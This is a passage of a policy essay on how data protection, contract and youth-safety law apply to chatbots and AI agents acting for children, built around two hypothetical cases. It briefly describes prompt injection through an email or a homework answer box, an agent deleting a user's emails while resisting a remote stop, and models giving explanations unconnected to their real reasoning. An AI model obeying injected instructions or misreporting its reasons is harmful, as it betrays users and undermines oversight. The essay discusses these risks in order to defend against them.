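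Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as speech. Limits on memory and data would probably be easier to defend than a ban on flattery, because they don't depend on what the chatbot says. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse quotes one of the law's sponsors, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, defending it as putting "real guardrails on how chatbots talk to children". Her statement explains the law's purpose but doesn't resolve its vagueness.

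Businesses and some researchers object that children would lose useful help. The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill covered homework tools, language-learning apps and shopping assistants. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms over blanket bans. Cruz made a similar point about the federal bill when he argued that an AI's memory helps children learn languages, and a tutor is indeed less useful if it forgets every few days which verbs a pupil gets wrong.

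Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that unlimited memory puts children at risk. More specifically, according to the bill's findings, a chatbot's safeguards weaken over long conversations, and companies use the personal data they retain to personalise answers and train models. *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), from Senator Edward Markey's office, adds that the bill would reduce the business incentives behind harmful designs. These are good reasons to stop a companion chatbot from using a lonely teenager's confidences to keep him talking, but weaker reasons to make a tutor forget a list of verbs. California's definition of memory partly reflects this difference by excluding information needed for a user's preferences, including educational settings.

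Memory can also help a company notice that a child is in danger, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT's alerts suggested. Markey's text lets companies use what a minor has typed to identify and address risks of harm, and California exempts information needed for a child's safety. New York's 12-hour limit has no such exception. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has been cutting herself and returns on Wednesday asking how to hide a scar, the law appears to bar the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to understand her question.

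## How the rules apply to an agent that takes many steps

Most of the rules described so far apply to one event at a time, such as a service collecting a birth date, a school disclosing a record, software picking a pupil's group, or a chatbot answering a teenager. An agent produces a series of such events and chooses each one partly based on the result of the last. Both test cases in the table continue for some weeks after the weekend they began.

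| Step | The school agent and the girl, 12 | The personal agent and the boy, 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads her falling quiz marks | Reads his messages, calendar and food orders |
| 2 | Opens the attendance register and counts three missed Mondays | Infers that he is sleeping badly and in a low mood, and saves this |
| 3 | Predicts that she will fail, and saves this | Declines a friend's invitation for Friday |
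| 4 | Moves her to a slower group | Tells the coach that he will miss Saturday |
| 5 | Gives her old seat to another pupil | Opens an account with a sleep app and accepts its terms |
| 6 | Emails her parents | Ticks a box that lets the app use data about his health |
| 7 | Books a counsellor during her art lesson | Pays for the first month |
| 8 | In January, reads its saved prediction and leaves her off the list for a mathematics competition | Cancels two more practices, after which the coach gives his place to another boy |

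### What regulators have published on agents

Data protection authorities began publishing on AI agents in late 2025. *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*, a survey by the law firm Egemenoğlu, lists work by the European Data Protection Supervisor from November 2025, the ICO from 8 January 2026 and Turkey's authority from 12 March. The Spanish authority, the AEPD, published a 71-page guide in February, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, CIANum, published a note in July, *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026). Singapore's voluntary framework, issued in January, advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance and decide where a person must approve its actions.

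The European documents hardly mention children. The legal chapter of the British report, the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, mentions age verification once but never mentions children. CIANum names education as a sensitive sector but doesn't discuss pupils. The AEPD reminds organisations that the limits on automated decisions about minors also apply to agents, but its guide excludes domestic use, which is how most teenagers would use a personal agent.

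The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) promised in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) to issue joint guidelines with the European Commission during 2026 on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together. CIANum suggests that the Board also write recommendations specifically for agents.

### Whether small effects add up

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to "a decision" that significantly affects someone. Of the girl's eight steps, only the move to a slower group comes near that threshold. None of the boy's steps does, since a missed party, a missed match and a month's subscription are ordinary. But by the end he has lost his place in the team, a friend thinks he is avoiding him, and a company he has never heard of holds data about his sleep.

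There is a good case for judging the steps together. If the deputy head had written down the steps affecting the girl as a plan, nobody would assess the seat, the email and the competition separately. The GDPR already allows for groups of acts, since it defines processing as an operation or a "set of operations". In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU read "decision" broadly to avoid a gap in protection. European environmental law applies the idea explicitly, so a developer can't avoid an impact assessment by splitting one large project into several small ones.

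One argument against adding up small effects is that the article refers to a decision in the singular. An organisation also has to know before it acts whether a person must decide. If every small effect counted, an assistant that had rearranged a teenager's week for two years would eventually cross the threshold, but nobody could identify which step crossed it. Other people's choices also contribute to the outcome, as when the coach gave the boy's place away.

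Treating the chain as one decision could weaken the protection. A school might argue that a teacher who approved the email was involved in the whole decision, so none of it was solely automated. CIANum notes that when a task involves many actions, it is hard to assess how much a person really supervised it, and that human approval of the final result may not be enough.

A sensible limit would count together the steps that rest on the same prediction about the same person, and require a human to review that prediction before the agent acts on it. The girl's last five steps would then form one decision, because all five rest on the forecast of failure. This test is untried. It also wouldn't help under American rules that list particular decisions. Under California's rules, for example, no number of small acts adds up to an expulsion.

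For now, risk assessments protect people from harm caused by an agent's many steps more than Article 22 does. The AEPD says that an agent sending information by email may not make an Article 22 decision but can still breach someone's confidentiality, and it expects organisations to manage that risk in advance. A school can assess the whole sequence, but it does so at the start of the school year, before anyone knows which steps the agent will take, and the assessment gives the pupil no right of her own. The AI Act has a similar weakness. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the Act's oversight rules are easier to interpret for one automated decision than for hundreds or thousands of linked ones.

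The AEPD warns that an agent's accuracy falls as a task requires more steps. If each of eight steps is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all eight are right only 66 per cent of the time (0.95⁸). In practice the errors are often linked. The girl's agent mistakes visits to the orthodontist for truancy, then carries out every later step correctly but based on that mistake.

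### Who is responsible for each step

The school is normally the controller for its agent, and the software company acts on the school's behalf. For other parties, the AEPD recommends working out what their roles would be if the school did the same job without an agent. A service that translated the email to the girl's parents into Polish would be working for the school with or without the agent.

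This comparison helps less when the agent makes a choice that staff would otherwise have made. Under EDPB guidelines from 2021, a service provider can settle minor technical matters, but only the controller should decide essential ones, including which data to use. Here the agent chose to open the attendance register. The school had given it access, which is probably enough to keep the school responsible. But if the company had programmed its agent to look for absences in every school it serves, the company might be a joint controller.

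The CJEU assesses joint responsibility separately for each data processing operation. In Fashion ID (2019), a clothing retailer had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The retailer shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. The same approach could work for an agent's steps if someone can establish who influenced each step.

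That is harder when several people instruct the same agent. Suppose the developer trained the boy's agent to look after users' well-being, his school connected it to a list of homework deadlines, his mother told it to protect his sleep, and he asked it to manage his week. The agent then cancels football. The school is probably responsible only for the homework data. The boy and his mother may have no legal duties, because the GDPR doesn't apply to people who use data purely for personal or household purposes. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *What is the household exemption?*, this exemption holds as long as they don't use the data for a professional or commercial activity or make it public.

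Companies can't use this exemption, and Recital 18 of the GDPR confirms that the regulation still applies to those that provide the means for household processing. The developer might argue that it only follows the boy's instructions. *Data subjects as controllers*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly explains that people who use a consumer chatbot can count as controllers of what they type and what it produces. If the developer's argument succeeded, the boy would be exempt and the developer would owe only the limited duties of a company that processes data for someone else, so no controller would owe duties to the friend whose messages the agent reads.

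The developer is better seen as a controller for the inference and the memory, because it built an agent that draws conclusions about mood and keeps them, while the boy didn't know there was anything to decide. The reason for the household exemption also fits his case poorly. According to van de Sloot's *Home is where the heart is*, legislators included it partly because they thought household activities were unlikely to cause significant harm. They weren't thinking of software that reads messages from forty classmates and acts on them.

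COPPA avoids part of this problem because its duties apply only to the operator of a commercial service. A parent or child doesn't become an operator by adding an instruction.

Even a clearly responsible party may not know enough to prevent harm. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know their models' weaknesses and customers know how they will use the models, but neither has the other's information. Companies also keep much of this information confidential. A bank might demand it in a contract, but a single school has much less bargaining power.

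### Whether "manage my week" is a purpose

The GDPR requires an organisation to have a specific purpose when it collects personal data. Goals for an agent such as "help pupils who are falling behind" or "manage my week" could justify almost any use of data. The ICO warns that organisations may set purposes too broadly to cover everything an agent might do.

*When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws* (National Law Review, 2026) argues that statements of purpose risk becoming "a legal fiction", because an agent can't pause in the middle of a task to check whether a new use of data is compatible with the old one. It gives the example of an agent that starts by counting steps from a fitness tracker and later infers burnout or a heart condition, which neither the developer nor the user could have predicted.

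The software that carries out an agent's requests can check each one before acting on it. IAPP's *Engineering GDPR compliance in the age of agentic AI* recommends moving privacy rules out of documents and into such checks. Navaie's *From Rights to Runtime* similarly proposes a gate that checks the purpose before data leaves the system.

A purpose can be specific even if the agent's goal is open-ended. The ICO advises organisations to specify a purpose for each stage of processing. The school could write that the agent compares quiz marks to find pupils whose results have dropped, checks attendance to see whether absence may explain the drop, and drafts a proposal for a teacher. If the agent then asked to open the counsellor's notes, the software would block the request because no stage needs them.

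When an organisation wants to reuse data for a new purpose, Article 6(4) of the GDPR requires it to consider, among other things, how closely the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the person. Using attendance data to find pupils who need help is fairly close to the reason schools record it. The boy ordered food because he was hungry, which has little to do with assessing his mental health. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still lists as an open question whether an agent stays within the original purpose when it retrieves stored data to inform its answer.

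A gate can control which files an agent opens but not everything the agent infers from them. The ICO therefore expects organisations to assess in advance whether an agent could infer health data. If it could, they need either to have a legal basis and meet one of the special conditions for such data, or to restrict the agent technically. Organisations can't easily rely on explicit consent unless the user has a genuine choice, for example because the agent also works without health data. The boy had no such choice, because nobody had told him that the agent would infer anything about his health.

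### What a right to contest is worth afterwards

On Monday morning, the girl's parents could ask the school to move her back, but the agent has given her old seat to another pupil, who has done nothing wrong and would have to leave to make room for her. Nobody at the football club owes the boy a review, because a volunteer coach made the last decision himself.

The legal timetable is also slow compared with an agent. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has one month to answer a request to correct or erase data, or three if the request is complex. The boy's agent could write dozens of messages in that time.

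Correcting a record doesn't automatically undo its effects either. The ICO describes a lettings company whose agent judges a possible tenant using wrong information. Because the agent may have drawn on many sources and made its own inferences, the original error and its consequences can be hard to find. In the girl's case, correcting the attendance register in November wouldn't stop the saved prediction from keeping her out of the competition in January. CIANum adds that an agent may hold contradictory or outdated versions of the same fact in several memories.

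European law offers two remedies after an agent has acted. If a school corrects or erases data, Article 19 requires it to tell everyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The counsellor would therefore learn that the truancy was a mistake. Article 82 gives a right to compensation, including for distress. The CJEU held in 2023 that the harm doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, but the person must prove it happened. The sums can be small. In 2025 an EU court applied the parallel rules for EU institutions and awarded a man €400 because the European Commission had unlawfully caused his IP address to be sent to the United States.

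Contesting a decision is most useful while its effects continue. A successful challenge could return the girl to her old group for the rest of the year and make the school check how the agent had counted other pupils' medical appointments. A challenge does much less for the boy's friend, who has already spent Friday with other people.

### Whether a 15-year-old can authorise an agent

The boy's agent accepts a contract, gives consent and spends money in his name. Different rules apply to each act, and data protection law doesn't cover them all. Article 8 of the GDPR, which sets the age at which children can consent to online services processing their data, expressly preserves each country's contract law.

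In England, most contracts don't bind a person under 18 unless they are for necessities or clearly benefit him, as an apprenticeship might. In most American states, a minor can cancel a contract while he is a minor or soon afterwards. Germany's "pocket money" rule makes a child's purchase valid once he has fully paid for it with money given to him for such things, so the rule wouldn't commit him to future months of a subscription. The sleep app's maker therefore takes a risk whenever it sells to a minor, with or without an agent.

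An agent can't give the boy more legal power than he has. A human representative can usually do for a minor only what the minor could validly do himself, and under California law a minor can't delegate power at all. It is unclear whether connecting software counts as delegating, because software can't be a legal representative. A United Nations model law on automated contracts, which Reed and colleagues cite, makes the user responsible for what the system agrees to, unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. That rule would determine whose contract it is, but not whether the contract binds a 15-year-old.

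The consent to use his health data is weaker still. Under the GDPR, consent must be an informed expression of the person's own wishes, and the boy never saw the box. In Planet49 (2019), the CJEU held that a box a company had ticked in advance didn't show consent, because the user might not have noticed it. The same problem arises when a user's own agent ticks the box, even if the user is an adult. The AEPD warns that agents could give consent or enter contracts for users by mistake or because of an attack, and says organisations shouldn't let them give consent automatically without some form of control. His mother couldn't solve this with a general permission in September, since she wouldn't have seen the box either.

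A 2014 case about purchases in children's games is a useful precedent for payments. Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million after the FTC alleged that it hadn't told parents that entering their password to approve one purchase in an app also let the child make unlimited further purchases for 15 minutes. A standing permission to an agent similarly allows further purchases, but may last for a year. If the boy's mother owns the card, she should know that the agent can keep making purchases and be able to set a limit.

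None of these rules covers the invitation or the football. Because a minor needs no legal capacity to turn down a party, contract law doesn't protect him if doing so loses him a friend, although it does protect him from a small subscription.

### Whether existing law is enough

One view is that the law needs enforcement more than new concepts. Data protection law puts the duties on the controller, whatever the technology. Reed and colleagues explain that a controller who deploys an agent able to choose its own methods has decided the purposes and means of processing. The agent's autonomy is therefore no defence. The Dutch tax authority tried such a defence after its software marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, arguing that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The data protection regulator rejected this argument.

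Law professor Ana Beduschi also argues that agents are tools and that the GDPR is not obsolete, according to the University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*. The ICO adds that organisations may not fully control how an agent behaves, but they do control whether to use it and how much risk to accept. This view has a practical advantage for children because a regulator can act now, and a school can't excuse a bad decision by saying that the software made it. A statute about today's agents might also be out of date before the girl leaves school.

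The opposing view is that the law gives people rights over single acts, while an agent can do harm through a series of them. A parent can consent to a collection, inspect a record or contest a decision. But the boy was harmed by a sequence of acts that were each harmless, and he has no right that applies to the sequence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that treating the agent as the controller's instrument settles who is liable, but not whether an action was "authorised, proportionate or reversible". Beduschi partly agrees, since she thinks the law must now oversee an evolving process as well as explain a single output.

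Reed and colleagues add that strict duties become less strict in practice. Regulators mainly expect organisations to have good systems for managing risk. No such system prevents every failure, so it is hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated one, such as placing a single pupil in the wrong group.

The first view is right about liability. In Europe, the girl's parents already know whom to hold responsible, and a new legal status for agents would only make this less clear. The view is weaker on prevention, because a deputy head can't work out from a duty to be fair which of eight steps needs a teacher. Regulators could fill much of that gap with guidance under the present law. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that the task is to make scattered existing duties work across a chain of companies rather than to invent new accountability.

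The argument is much less convincing in the United States, because it depends on a general, technology-neutral law, and no general federal privacy statute gives the boy rights against the maker of his agent. At 15, he is too old for COPPA, which may not cover what a company infers even about a 12-year-old. The FTC could still act against an unfair or deceptive product.

### Approval, reversal and limits on access

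The AEPD recommends human approval before an agent takes high-impact, unusual or irreversible actions. Its examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. The right safeguard depends on how reversible the action is.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a prediction | Yes, if the school or company can find every copy | An expiry date, and a link to the data behind it |
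| Moving the girl to another group | Mostly, within a few days | A teacher approves it first |
| Giving away her old seat | Only at another pupil's expense | The school holds the seat for two weeks |
| Writing to parents, friends or a coach | No, although a correction is possible | The agent saves a draft |
| Consenting to the use of health data | Partly, since the company may already have used the data | The agent can't give consent |
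| Paying for an app | Usually, with a refund | A spending limit and no automatic renewals |

The agent could present its whole plan at once to avoid a stream of requests that nobody reads. The deputy head would then see on one page that a forecast based on three absences leads to a new group, a lost seat, an email and a missed art lesson. This would also solve much of the problem of cumulative effects, because he would judge the steps together before any of them happened.

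If a mother had to approve every reply an agent sent to her teenage son's friends, she would be reading his private conversations. It would make more sense for her to approve contracts and spending while he approves his own messages. But the Youth AI Privacy Act's ban on unprompted output could stop the agent from asking for his approval.

Limiting an agent's tools reduces the number of actions someone has to approve. The AEPD describes a rule from computer security called the "Rule of 2". An agent may process material from unverified sources, have access to sensitive information, or act automatically, but it should never do all three without supervision. The boy's agent does all three. A classmate could email him a hidden instruction to forward his last ten conversations, and the agent might follow it as though he had written it. The school agent has the same weakness if it reads homework,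 since a pupil could type an instruction into an answer box. Requiring approval before either agent sends anything would prevent it from doing all three unsupervised.

CIANum suggests separate memory stores for separate tasks, with entries that expire automatically. A four-week expiry would have removed the forecast about the girl before the agent drew up the competition list. It would also remove a correct forecast about a pupil who was still struggling, so the agent would have to look at that pupil's recent marks again, as a good teacher would anyway.

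CIANum also wants users to have an emergency stop. It describes an employee of a large technology company who found her agent deleting many of her work emails and had difficulty stopping it remotely. A stop button would help the boy if he noticed the messages in time, but not the girl, who was asleep and had no access to the agent.

### Logs that parents can read

CIANum proposes that users should be able to see, for each task, which data the agent used, which outside services it contacted, what they exchanged and in what order. If the girl's parents had such a log, they would find the three Mondays within minutes. In an American school, their right to see it depends on whether it counts as an education record. The log should come from the software that carries out the actions, not from the model's account of its reasons. Reed and colleagues note that a model can give a plausible explanation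 that may have nothing to do with how it reached the result.

The same log would show a 15-year-old's parents whom he writes to, what his friends tell him and what the agent infers about his mood. He might have good reasons to keep some of that from them, and his friends never agreed to share their messages with his parents. His parents could instead see a shorter version that lists payments, new accounts and the number of messages sent, while he sees everything. They would then learn about the sleep app but not about the friend's invitation.

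Companies also have a reason to keep poor logs. Reed and colleagues observe that an organisation creates evidence against itself by monitoring its system closely, but can plead ignorance if it barely monitors. Voluntary logs are therefore likely to be poorest in the cases where parents most need them. The AI Act's duty to keep logs should cover the school agent from December 2027, but it probably won't cover the boy's agent.
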